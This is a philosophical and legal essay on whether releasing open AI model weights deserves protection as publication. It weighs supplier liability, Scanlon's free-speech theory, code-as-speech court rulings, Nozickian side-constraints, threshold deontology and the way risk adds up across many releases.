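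A supplier owes compensation only if harm has occurred, but even a minor fault can be enough. In one of Bazargan-Forward's cases, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal drives it and damages people's property. If the vandal escapes, the property owners may demand compensation from the worker. The worker owes it even though the vandal chose freely. Bazargan-Forward argues that the worker then has a complaint against the vandal, who has turned the worker's mistake into a contribution to a crime.

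Courts sometimes trace liability through several people's choices. In *Henningsen v. Markowitz*, a New York court held that a shop owner's wrongdoing was still "potentially active" many months later, when a child was injured after four other people had intervened. The court asked whether the force the defendant set in motion had come to rest in apparent safety. *Proximate Cause Explained* doubts that this was the court's real reason. The test would also not be easy to apply to weights, because a file on a disk is at rest until someone runs it but does not become safer with time.

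People can be justifiably restrained even if they are not at fault and have caused no harm. Nozick accepts that people may forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, though having epilepsy is not a wrong. He adds that those who forbid a risky act that might have turned out harmless must compensate the people they disadvantage. They owe the person with epilepsy only the amount by which his taxi fares exceed what the car would have cost him. On the same principle, a state that stopped a blameless laboratory from releasing a model might pay to host it so that honest researchers could still use it. Nozick would not necessarily let the state override the laboratory's objection by compensating it, since an attack with a model requires a further wrong decision and a crash caused by epilepsy does not. But his example shows that having done nothing wrong, though a good objection to punishment, is not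 a complete objection to a restriction.

### From a textbook to a pathogen

The relieving view and the preventive view lead to the same conclusion about some suppliers and different conclusions about others. A chemistry textbook, for example, can be published freely under both. A poisoner might learn from it, but would still have to work out what to make, obtain the materials and avoid being caught. The reason on the relieving view is that the poisoner chooses the crime, and on the preventive view that the textbook's value is enormous and it gives any particular poisoner little help.

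A guide to picking locks is more specific. It also serves locksmiths, hobbyists and people who have lost their keys, and the worst likely result is a burglary, so both views should still allow it. As instructions become more specific, fewer readers have an innocent use for them. Almost nobody but a robber needs the alarm plans of one bank. Nozick's broader principle would still protect those plans, while a preventive principle would let the state suppress them.

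How much blame a gun seller deserves depends largely on what he knows about the buyer. Bazargan-Forward describes a dealer who sells a rifle to an assassin while suspecting that she means to use it for a crime. Her later choice does little to excuse him. If the dealer suspects nothing, he is not to blame, yet most states that license gun sales would still require him to check. The view that a later wrongdoer's choice relieves the supplier of responsibility has difficulty explaining that requirement. Someone who posts model weights knows nothing about any individual user but may be almost certain that, among a million users, a few intend harm. That knowledge is a weaker ground for blame than the dealer's suspicion, but it may be just as strong a ground for precautions.

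Suppose that someone gives samples of a lethal virus to anybody who asks, and that each recipient can grow more and pass it on. Even Nozick's weaker principle would allow a ban if the virus might escape by accident, because the harm wouldn't depend on anyone else's wrong decision. Now suppose the samples come in containers that open only when someone deliberately releases the virus. Even then, hardly anyone would let the giveaway continue, because the scale of the possible harm changes the verdict. A defender of the relieving view must either accept the giveaway or admit that another person's choice no longer relieves the supplier of responsibility when enough lives are at stake.

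Posted weights resemble the virus in that recipients can copy them without limit and nobody can recall them. They are closer to the textbook in that they have a wide range of legitimate uses and cannot infect anyone by themselves, so a biological attacker would still need materials, equipment and some skill.

Where a particular model belongs depends on how easily someone can use it to do harm. Unlike a textbook, a model can answer each question a particular attacker gets stuck on. If it adds little to what a patient reader could find in a library, both views protect its release. If it could take a novice through each step of making a pathogen, it would be close to the virus, and the attacker's free choice would be a poor reason to allow its release. Helping with a cyberattack is closer to committing one, because a model with the right tools can carry out much of the attack itself. A single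 verdict on all open-weight models would therefore be a mistake.

### Responsibility after control has gone

Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argued in July 2026 that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. For example, someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws in its code. He points to American law, which divides duties over drunk driving between drivers and bars. Drivers must obey an alcohol limit. Bars need a licence, which they can lose, and in many states they may be liable if they serve a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

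The bar is liable even though the customer chose to drink and drive, so Buytaert's position is not a version of the relieving view. The bar comparison also shows why downstream control sometimes gives little protection. A bartender can see that a customer is drunk and refuse to serve him, but an attacker who runs a model on his own computer decides which tools it may use, what it records and whether anyone approves its actions. The attacker then controls every safeguard that Buytaert assigns to the product builder.

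Buytaert accepts that some models could greatly help people to cause mass casualties, and that nobody might have "meaningful control" over such a model after its release. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was this dangerous, but he thought it was only a matter of time. His principle implies that the developer of such a model is responsible for the decision to give up control. It would be perverse if a developer could escape responsibility by making a release impossible to undo.

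A court deciding blame or compensation can judge the decision to release a model years later. Officials who want to prevent the harm have to judge it before the release, unless someone outside the AI industry can still block the attack. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order, whichever model the customer consulted. Where such checks would stop most attackers, officials have a strong reason to rely on them first, because they don't restrict honest users of the model.

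## Does freedom to publish cover model weights?

A laboratory that releases model weights wants more protection from regulation than a driving school, which the state may regulate for ordinary reasons. The laboratory argues that it deserves this protection because releasing weights is a form of publication. Whether that argument succeeds depends on why publishing deserves special treatment, since a reason that covers a journal article may not cover a file of 405 billion numbers.

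Defenders of free publication have mostly argued that it lets people find and correct errors, that readers are entitled to judge for themselves, that speakers have an interest in making their thoughts known, and that officials who choose what everyone else may know are likely to abuse that power.

### Errors and the freedom of research

Mill's argument about error fits scientific papers closely, because a paper puts a claim in front of people who would like to refute it. Source code can expose a claim to refutation even better. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit observed that cryptographers turn each other's source code into working programs and test whether they are secure.

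Open weights, like published research, let outsiders check claims. Outsiders have to test a model to check its developer's claim that it will not help with weapons. A hosted version allows fewer tests than open weights do, and it may change before anyone can repeat them.

The need to check research claims supports broad access to model weights for critics, but not a right to give the model to everybody. Checking a claim doesn't require a million downloads. A handful of testers chosen by the developer or the government isn't enough either, because both may prefer testers who find nothing, and errors are sometimes found by someone nobody would have thought to invite.

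Torsten Wilholt (2010), in *Scientific Freedom*, examines two arguments for leaving researchers alone. The first is that a scientific community does better when its members choose their own approaches than when an authority assigns them, because nobody can tell in advance which approach will succeed. Few university groups can afford to train a large model, and released weights let them try things the developer would never have funded. But this argument supports a practice only while its benefits outweigh its harms, and the benefits of a release that led to an epidemic would not. The second argument is political. Citizens rely on science when they decide what they want from government, so the people in power should not control what science finds. This applies with some force to AI research, because citizens now have to form views about AI, but it protects what researchers learn about a model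 more clearly than it protects releasing the model.

Philip Kitcher is more sceptical. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he denies that researchers have a right to pursue any question they like. He values free inquiry because it helps people to live by their own plans, but some research may predictably make this harder for people who are already disadvantaged, for example when a prejudiced public seizes on weak evidence about differences between groups. He thinks researchers then have a duty to stop. Kitcher nevertheless opposes legal bans on such research, partly because people would take a ban as a sign that the authorities were hiding the truth. This reason applies poorly to model weights, because suppressing a theory may win it believers, but keeping a model on the developer's servers does not make it more useful to an attacker.

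### Readers, speakers and officials

American courts have often protected the reader as well as the writer. Barthold (2026) collects the cases in *AI + 1A*. In one from 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold concludes that Americans have a right to receive what a language model writes, whatever the origin of the text. A federal judge in Florida doubted this in a 2025 lawsuit over a chatbot, writing that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

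Barthold's argument is about outputs. To extend it to weights, a laboratory has to explain why readers need the weights themselves when they could query a hosted model. It has two decent answers. The host decides which questions the model will answer, as Hugging Face found when it tried to investigate its intruder. The host can also record who asked what, which may deter people from asking about an illness or a banned political movement, much as the postcard might deter them from ordering a magazine. Running a model on their own computer gives people privacy similar to that of reading a paper or source code. But these answers show only that readers need some capable model of their own, and a state that stops one dangerous release may leave them many other models.

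The speaker's interest in free speech applies least well to model weights. The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin bases free speech on what a thinking person needs. Her list, which Scanlon (2011) quotes in a comment on her work, includes believing true things about oneself and one's surroundings, exercising the imagination, and becoming a distinctive individual. Someone who writes a paper may be doing several of these things at once, and so may a programmer, since source code shows how its author approached a problem. But a training process sets a model's weights, and the people who ran it cannot tell from the numbers what they have said. A developer who designs a model's character has a stronger claim to be expressing something, though users could usually experience that character just as well in a hosted version.

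Of the reasons for protecting publication, distrust of officials applies best to model weights, at least for language models. The export rules in the *Bernstein* case show what people fear. They let officials refuse a licence whenever publication seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, set no deadline once an application had gone to the President, and barred courts from reviewing the decision. The Ninth Circuit found that some people in the field had begun to censor themselves for fear of the licensing office. The judges contrasted these rules with building permits, which officials might deny to a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, but which are too clumsy for regular censorship.

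A licence for releasing a language model would be much more useful to a censor than a building permit, because officials can ask the model about politics before they decide. Chinese regulators already do something like this. According to Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, they review training data and sample answers to make sure that models express ideas the regulators consider right. Censorship is hardly a concern with a model that only predicts how proteins fold. Because the concern is that officials might refuse a licence for political reasons, rules that limited them to testing for dangerous abilities and let the laboratory appeal would remove much of it.

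### Scanlon and the recipe

In "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972), T. M. Scanlon proposed what he called the Millian principle, under which a state may not justify a legal restriction on expression by citing either of two kinds of harm, even if the harm would not have happened without the expression. The first is harm people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs. The second is harm from acts people perform because the expression persuaded them the acts were worth performing.

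Scanlon derived the principle from a view about legitimate authority. Citizens must be able to accept a state's authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Such people decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting, so they could not give the state the power to keep arguments from them on the ground that they might be convinced. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* stress that the principle limits the state's authority and gives nobody a right to a particular act of speech. It may therefore rule out one reason for banning a pamphlet but not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes the theory as a kind of side-constraint on the state.

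Scanlon then imagines a misanthropic inventor who finds an easy way for anyone to make nerve gas at home. He thinks the law could stop the inventor from handing out or broadcasting the recipe as clearly as it could stop him from handing out the gas. The recipe is expression by any definition, but the principle does not protect it because it causes harm without convincing anyone of anything. Scanlon distinguishes expression that moves people to act by pointing out what they take to be good reasons from expression that leads to action in other ways, such as "providing them with the means to do what they wanted to do anyway".

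This example may matter more for open weights than the dispute over whether weights are speech. A laboratory could win that dispute and still have no protection from Scanlon's principle, because officials fear that a model would give an attacker roughly the same help as the recipe.

The principle does forbid some restrictions on weights. Officials could not block a release on the grounds that the model would mislead people about vaccines or argue well for revolution, and China's reviews of models' political answers would clearly violate the principle. If officials worry both about what a model might persuade people to believe and about the help it gives attackers, they would have to show that the help to attackers alone justifies the restriction.

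The line between reasons and means is not always clear. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes include the case of someone who tells a robber that a particular bank has lax security. The information makes the robbery easier and also gives the robber a reason to choose that bank. A laboratory might say the same of the recipe, because learning that an attack is easy may make it seem worth attempting. But Scanlon excludes harm only if it is connected to the expression "merely" through persuasion, and the poisoner also had to learn what to do. A chatbot can blur the line further by talking someone into an attack and supplying the steps in the same conversation, but officials can still object to the steps without objecting to the persuasion.

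Scanlon gave up the principle in *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979). According to Cohen-Almagor (2019), in *Racism and hate speech*, he had tried it on several cases and decided that it ruled out too many reasons for restricting expression. For example, the principle would stop the state from preventing the harm of false advertising, because that harm consists largely in false beliefs.

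Scanlon's later theory starts from three sets of interests. Participants want access to means of expression, audiences want information and opinion, and bystanders benefit from living among people who have both. Freedom of expression consists of the limits on government needed to protect these interests without placing an intolerable burden on others. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) calls his early appeal to autonomy a mistake. He still thinks that governments may not restrict political speech on the grounds that it will lead citizens to false beliefs, but now because people have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics, which a government with that power would threaten. Godfrey-Smith (2026) draws on the early theory to support wide tolerance of expression, while noting that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

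The revised theory still doesn't protect the inventor, because almost nobody has a good use for the recipe. A general-purpose model has a stronger claim to protection, because students, writers and researchers have many uses for it, and some of those uses are themselves expression. The laboratory therefore has a stronger case for releasing the model under the revised theory than under the original one. Officials also have a stronger case for restricting it, because the revised theory rules out fewer harms in advance as grounds for restriction.

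### What American courts made of code

American judges had to decide what counts as publication when the government restricted the export of encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had described his encryption method, Snuffle, in a paper, in source code and later in English instructions. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export any of them, though it later said the paper didn't need one. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything by itself, because Bernstein had left out an essential component. He meant the code to show how the method would work and to make a political point, since the rules controlled encryption software but not the freely available components from which he thought anyone could build it.

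The Ninth Circuit ruled in his favour. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to use, and that cryptographers express ideas in it much as mathematicians do in equations. The government argued that code can control a machine directly, but the judges did not think this removed its protection, because computers would soon respond to spoken commands too. They offered no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. That September, the court's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) granted a rehearing and withdrew the opinion. The full court never ruled, so the best-known decision on code as speech has no legal force, although other judges have often cited it.

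Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on a website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing such code without a licence, but not an electronic version that included the software. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, just as musicians use scores that most people cannot read. The code's function becomes relevant later, when a court examines the government's reasons for restricting it. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether those reasons were good enough.

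In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court considered a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Rozenshtein recounts that the court agreed code can be speech but upheld an order against distributing the program. The judges reasoned that a recipe has no effect until a cook understands it and acts on it, whereas someone who understands none of a program's code can run it with a single click.

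Language models fall between the two. A person still has to understand and carry out a model's laboratory instructions, but a model can run much of a cyberattack itself. The argument from *Corley* is therefore stronger against releasing a capable hacking model than against releasing one whose risks are biological.

The law professor Orin Kerr argued that the reasoning in the *Junger* ruling would make almost anything count as expression. The best way to explain a new padlock design, for example, is to hand someone the lock and let them take it apart. On the court's reasoning, that makes the padlock an expressive means of exchanging ideas about padlocks. Kicking someone in the shins would likewise be an excellent way of communicating the concept of kicking someone in the shins. If everything counts as expression about itself, publishing gets no more protection than anything else.

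A defender of *Junger* can answer that programmers write code for each other to read, whereas nobody makes padlocks to be read. That defence works for source code but does little for weights. Rozenshtein prints the code for a toy model beside its weights. Anyone with a rudimentary knowledge of the programming language can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can get nothing from the list of numbers. *Code as Embedded Speech, Machine, and Service* (Camp and Syme, 2001) had already proposed treating source code as speech and object code as a class of machine, and weights would seem to belong in the second category. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) similarly classifies sharing weights as conduct, which it says is compatible with recognising listeners' rights in what a model writes.

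*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the protection of code as a real constitutional barrier to restricting published weights. That may turn out to be right, but the three rulings do not establish it, because two concerned source code that people wrote for other people, and the distributors lost the third.

### Specimens, anthologies and printing presses

Researchers study model weights, so a laboratory can argue that releasing them is publishing scientific data. Most people can't interpret weights, but the same is true of seismograph readings, which are scientific data. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, and rarely as a description of the world. That is true of most people who download a model, but less true of researchers who study how it represents language.

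But being an object of study is not enough to bring weights under freedom to publish. Biologists study bacteria and send each other samples, yet few would call a rule about mailing dangerous samples censorship, as they would a rule against reporting their results. Weights have a stronger claim than bacteria because the file is an exact record of what a paper describes, so releasing it lets others check the paper's findings, as depositing a dataset does. A laboratory that makes this case is relying on the earlier argument about error, which supports giving copies only to as many people as are needed to check the findings.

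Paradis replies more boldly that weights are data, and that the instructions are in the software that uses them. He argues that the data encode an enormous body of human expression, which people choose with care. Their choices affect the model's output, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court said in 2024, in a case about social media feeds, that compiling other people's speech can itself be expression. Paradis also thinks it does not matter that nobody can read the weights, because a digital image is also unintelligible until software decodes it.

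The comparison with images shows that people can publish things others can't read with the naked eye. But software that decodes a photograph returns the picture the photographer took, while software that runs a model returns text that nobody wrote. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, gives the example of a chatbot that names Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that its user and everyone at the company might reject. Training on human writing doesn't settle whether releasing a model's weights counts as publishing either. A phone keyboard that guesses the next word may also have learned from people's writing, and hardly anyone would consider the keyboard a collection of that writing.

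Paradis's argument works best for a model built to express a view, such as the chatbot he mentions that the Chinese Communist Party created to represent Xi Jinping's political thought. Releasing the weights of such a model would be fairly close to publishing a tract. If the model could also help with pathogens, that ability would add nothing to its message, so a state that objected only to the ability would not be objecting to the message.

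A more modest reply is that people need tools to speak. A state that banned printing presses would be attacking free speech, even though presses are not themselves speech. Salib and his co-authors accept a version of this. They regard general AI systems as tools for composing and refining expression, and say that the First Amendment protects such tools, though less than it protects speech. They would expect courts to strike down a law against models that criticise the government. But they would uphold a safety rule that happened to block a release, just as a state may ban outdoor fires in a dry year even if the ban temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

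Rozenshtein also accepts that users may have a claim. Even if a video game's object code is not speech, that alone would not allow the government to ban the game's sale. Similarly, restrictions on weights might violate users' rights if they kept people from using models. He doubts that restrictions would have this effect, since most users rely on hosted services. But hosted services are not an adequate substitute for someone whose questions the host refuses to answer or whose drafts must stay private.

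Treating weights as tools also fits the reasons people commonly give for wanting them. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run", and of these activities only inspecting is much like reading.

### Publication, part publication or tool

If weights are only tools, the laboratory has just an ordinary liberty to release them, like that of the man in Husak's example who runs a school for bank robbers. Users then have the stronger claim, so officials have to consider what options a restriction leaves them. Someone who wants help with a pamphlet loses little if the state blocks one dangerous release and many other open models remain. A ban on all open weights would harm that person more, because they would have to rely on a company that can read the draft and refuse to help. A series of narrow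 restrictions could have the same effect, so officials would have to consider the restrictions together as well as separately.

If weights are partly publication, the state may restrict them for what they enable people to do but not for the ideas they convey. It must leave laboratories free to publish papers, source code and most test results. It may not favour models for their opinions, and it should give independent critics a way to examine any model whose release it restricts. For language models, this option best fits the reasons for free publication. The need to find errors and the distrust of officials both give some reason to protect weights, while the speaker's interest gives very little. But critics and attackers need the same file, so most restrictions that hinder attackers will also reduce scrutiny. How much of that loss is acceptable depends on how dangerous the model is.

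If releasing weights fully counts as publication, any order to withhold them is an order not to publish, whatever its purpose and however many other models people can use. Someone who believes that freedom to publish rules out such orders regardless of the consequences must accept this option, or at least a very generous version of the previous one. They must also explain why the state may suppress Scanlon's recipe, which is clearly publication, but not a model that would help a poisoner just as much.

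## Publication freedom as a side-constraint

If freedom to publish rules out an order to withhold weights whatever the consequences, it must be more than one reason among others. In chapter 3 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick explains how a right could have this force. A moral theory may make respect for rights part of the goal that everyone should promote, in which case people should do whatever leaves the fewest violations overall, with serious violations counting for more. Or it may treat rights as what Nozick calls side constraints. A person should then set aside every act that violates a constraint, however much it would advance their goal, and choose from the rest the act that advances it most.

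Nozick calls the goal version a "utilitarianism of rights". It could require officials to punish a man they know to be innocent if that would stop a mob from burning and killing in a neighbourhood, because the mob would violate many more people's rights. A side-constraint would still forbid the punishment.

The two versions can also lead to different decisions about open weights. Suppose officials expect one laboratory's release to lead to a cyberattack, and expect a frightened parliament to respond by banning all open-weight releases for ten years. Blocking this release would avert the ban and allow perhaps two hundred later releases. An official whose goal is as much free publication as possible should block it. An official who treats the freedom as a side-constraint must not, because she would be violating it herself, even if only to prevent a larger violation by parliament. She may campaign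 against the ban and help hospitals prepare for the attack. If parliament passes the ban anyway, people will have less freedom to publish than if she had blocked the release, but she will not have violated anyone's rights.

Critics find this paradoxical, since someone who cares so much about a right should presumably want fewer violations of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* traces the paradox to the assumptions that acts are wrong because of their bad results and that bad results can be added up across different people. Nozick rejects the second assumption. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, so the same person suffers and benefits. But when officials sacrifice one person for others, that person gets nothing back, and Nozick denies that any larger "social entity" exists whose gain could make up for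 the loss.

### The argument for an absolute right to release

Applied to open weights, the argument runs as follows:

1. People have a right to publish.
2. Releasing weights is publishing.
3. An order forbidding a release violates that right.
4. The state may not violate anyone's rights, even to reduce the total amount of harm or the total number of violations.
5. So the state may not forbid a release, however much harm that would prevent.

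The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 2 is doubtful if the reasons for protecting publication apply only partly to weights, but Nozick would not need it. The constraint he derives forbids aggression. A laboratory that posts a file attacks nobody, so on his view a state that threatened its staff with prison would be the aggressor, whatever the file contained. This argument avoids the dispute about whether weights are speech, but it gives publishing no special protection, and anyone who makes it must also accept the sale of untested medicines to willing buyers. Researchers who want a right that covers their work and leaves medicine licensing alone need a separate argument, which Nozick does not supply.

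Premise 4 depends on Nozick's claim that nobody may use or sacrifice one person for the sake of others. The officials in the mob example clearly use the innocent man, because their plan works only if he suffers. Officials who block a release don't need the laboratory in that way, because they would have what they wanted if it had never existed. The laboratory can answer that it still bears a loss for other people's benefit, and Nozick objects to that too. But his objection is much more persuasive when a man loses his liberty or life than when a laboratory loses the chance to release a model.

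A right can also have some protection without having absolute protection. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The fact that people live separate lives may well show that officials cannot treat one person's loss as cancelled by another's gain, but it doesn't show that no gain to others, however large, could justify a loss.

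### How far the defenders of open models go

People who defend open models on grounds of freedom mostly argue for something weaker than this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, challenged the export controls on encryption software in the 1990s. Writing in 2026 about the order that led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models, EFF repeats that code is speech and adds that freedom of expression requires access to tools such as language models. It considers export controls especially easy to abuse. Officials had singled out one company while leaving models with similar hacking abilities under a voluntary testing scheme. Yet EFF accepts that the cybersecurity risks "may ultimately justify limited regulations" if the rules are evenhanded and no more burdensome than necessary, which is inconsistent with premise 4.

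Zuzanna Warso comes closest to premise 2 in Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023). She argues that models encode and communicate ideas, so restricting their distribution interferes with the freedom of researchers and developers. She compares releasing a model to publishing a book on how to set up a biology laboratory, which a few readers might misuse. But she says these liberties are not absolute. She argues that precautionary laws would be disproportionate because the evidence of extreme risk in 2023 was mostly speculation. Better evidence could therefore change her conclusion.

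Matthew Petti's *China Has Become an Excuse To Crack Down on AI Freedom*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, also starts from the encryption dispute. It describes a coalition of China hawks and AI safety activists that wants to "stamp out the freedom to choose". This is mainly companies' freedom to run the model they prefer on their own computers, which the Trump administration considered taking away for Chinese models. A side-constraint could protect that freedom too, but it would protect people who already have the weights and would not establish that a laboratory must be free to give them the weights.

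In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues that dissidents need open-weight models. Gladstein imagines an activist who has one night to plan a protest. If she asks a hosted model for help, the company can read her questions, and her government may later demand them or a spy may steal them. In many countries she could not pay for the service, because she has no card from a bank the company trusts. An open-weight model on her own laptop avoids both problems. Gladstein concludes that losing open weights would be a catastrophe for human rights, journalism and democracy. This is a serious argument, and it gives officials a strong reason to keep capable open models available. But because it rests on consequences, officials can still weigh how much a particular release would help dissidents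 against how much an attack would harm everyone else.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, wrote the best-known early case against licensing, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that the law should regulate how people use models, not their development. He reasoned that a model only turns some numbers into other numbers and cannot hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something, so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard instead distinguished releasing a model from deploying it in a product, and pointed out that laws aimed at release would spare the largest companies, which mostly deploy models rather than release them.

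If the weights may be published because they are harmless numbers, so may Scanlon's nerve-gas recipe, which is also harmless until somebody follows it. Howard's main argument was that if only a few companies and officials had full use of the most powerful technology in history, everyone else would depend on them, and other groups would steal the models or fight for them. Howard accepted rules for high-risk uses, disclosure requirements, and safety checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure such as chemical laboratories. Howard also urged patience because "we have time", citing a forecast of a less than 1 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2043. Readers who expect such systems much sooner have less reason to wait, but the timing would not matter if the argument rested on a side-constraint.

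### The rights of possible victims

The argument for an absolute right leaves out the rights of the people an attacker might kill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a right to do something normally combines a liberty, meaning no duty not to do it, with a claim that others not interfere. If the laboratory owes the possible victims a duty not to release the model, it has no liberty to release it, and no claim against officials who stop it.

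The victims' right not to be attacked isn't enough to create such a duty. They would need a right not to be exposed to the risk by the laboratory itself.

Nozick asks how small a chance of harm violates a person's rights and finds no good answer in the natural-rights tradition. He considers a fixed limit on expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. But people in that tradition hold that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the limit could hardly be above a penny. The imagined release adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people. If that danger is spread evenly over eight billion people, each person's chance of dying is one in eight million. If a life counts as $10 million, an invented figure, the expected harm to each person is $1.25, which is 125 times the limit, so the release would violate the rights of everyone alive. Many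 factories, railways and careless drivers would also violate people's rights under this test, so Nozick cannot use it.

He also discusses the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let each other impose "normal" risks of death because each gains the freedom to do the same. This argument works fairly well for drivers but less well for a laboratory, since hardly any of the people the laboratory endangers will ever release a model, and a chance of mass death is not obviously a normal risk. Many of them may benefit from the release in other ways, but nobody asked them to accept those benefits in place of the freedom to impose similar risks.

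In his chapter on risk, Nozick also considers allowing a dangerous act if the person who does it compensates anyone it injures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this weakens a right from a power to refuse into a claim to payment, and is hard to reconcile with Nozick's description of individuals as inviolable. Offering compensation would hardly help the laboratory in the case of catastrophic misuse, because no insurer can compensate a million dead people, and when compensation is impossible, people regain the full right to refuse. Nozick also asks why some people should have to bear the costs of others' freedom.

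None of this proves that a release violates the victims' rights, because an attacker's decision still comes between the release and the harm. But to defend the laboratory whatever the consequences, the absolutist has to take the awkward position that its right to publish is perfectly firm, while other people's right not to face a risk of death is too vague to count.

### A constraint with a threshold

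Nozick left open whether constraints are absolute, saying in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate them to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011) gives the traditional Roman Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person as an example of an absolute constraint. It reports that other deontologists would override a constraint if that were the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

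The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who called himself a "threshold deontologist", defended a constraint of this second type in 1989. According to Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore thinks that nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, even though this would save more people than it harmed, but that torture becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if enough lives are at stake.

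A threshold constraint on stopping publication would have the same structure. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 deaths, again an invented figure. If releasing a model would lead to 50 deaths and do very little good, officials who simply weighed harms and benefits would block it, but officials bound by the constraint could not. If the release would lead to a million deaths, either group could block it. The constraint is attractive because defenders of free publication need not accept a million deaths, yet officials cannot reconsider whether to allow publication whenever a release carries some modest danger.

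Alexander objects that thresholds are, in the words of *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary". They look arbitrary because a single death can decide whether the state may intervene. If the threshold is 10,000 deaths, the state must stand aside at 9,999, although nobody thinks that the last victim matters more than the others. This is probably the lesser problem, since a voting age of eighteen is also arbitrary by a day or a month but still separates children from adults well enough.

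The charge that thresholds are ad hoc is more troubling, since a theory that forbids trading people off against each other seems to leave no room for a point at which such trade-offs become permissible. Nozick makes a related point about a tool lent to you on the condition that you not use it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds a specified amount. He says the tool isn't completely yours, but it is still a tool. By the same reasoning, a person whose rights lapse when others gain enough would remain partly a means to their ends. Someone who agrees with Arneson can accept this, because if people's separateness supports constraints only to some extent, a threshold marks that extent and needs no further justification.

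Freedom to publish raises a different difficulty, because Moore's examples are torture and killing, and blocking a release does much less to a laboratory than torture does to its victim. Saving far fewer lives should therefore be enough to justify it. The threshold should be lower for a week's delay than for a permanent ban, and lower still for a duty to fill in a form. Once every restriction has its own threshold, set by how much it takes away, a threshold constraint starts to look like ordinary weighing with a heavy presumption in favour of the publisher. The remaining difference is that below the threshold officials are not allowed to weigh the two sides at all, even when they are sure of the result.

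### Twenty releases

A threshold of 10,000 deaths would be easy to apply if officials knew what each release would cause, but they have only probabilities. In the example of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths, they might calculate 1,000 expected deaths and allow the release. If they instead considered only the size of the possible disaster, the release would far exceed the threshold, and so would the virology textbook. A compromise is to lift the constraint only when the chance of catastrophe reaches some minimum, such as 1 per cent.

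Lines of this last kind have a defect that Jackson and Smith (2006) identified in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody knows whether he means to kill them. If he doesn't, he is innocent, and an absolutist forbids killing him. It seems sensible to permit the shot if the chance that he is innocent is below some limit. Now suppose there are two such skiers, each above a different group of ten. The chance that each is innocent may be just below the limit while the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it, so the rule would permit each shot on its own but forbid taking both.

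In that example, the uncertainty is about whether an act would break the constraint. With open weights, it is about whether the danger is great enough to lift the constraint, but the same arithmetic problem arises. Suppose, using invented figures, that twenty laboratories each release a model, that each release independently carries a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that the state may block only releases that carry at least a 1 per cent chance. The state must then allow all twenty. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, which is more than nine times the level at which the state could have blocked a single release.

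The assumption of independence matters because the problem is real only to the extent that each release brings a new danger. If all twenty models would help the same few attackers with the same task, the later releases may add almost no risk, and the total could stay close to 0.5 per cent.

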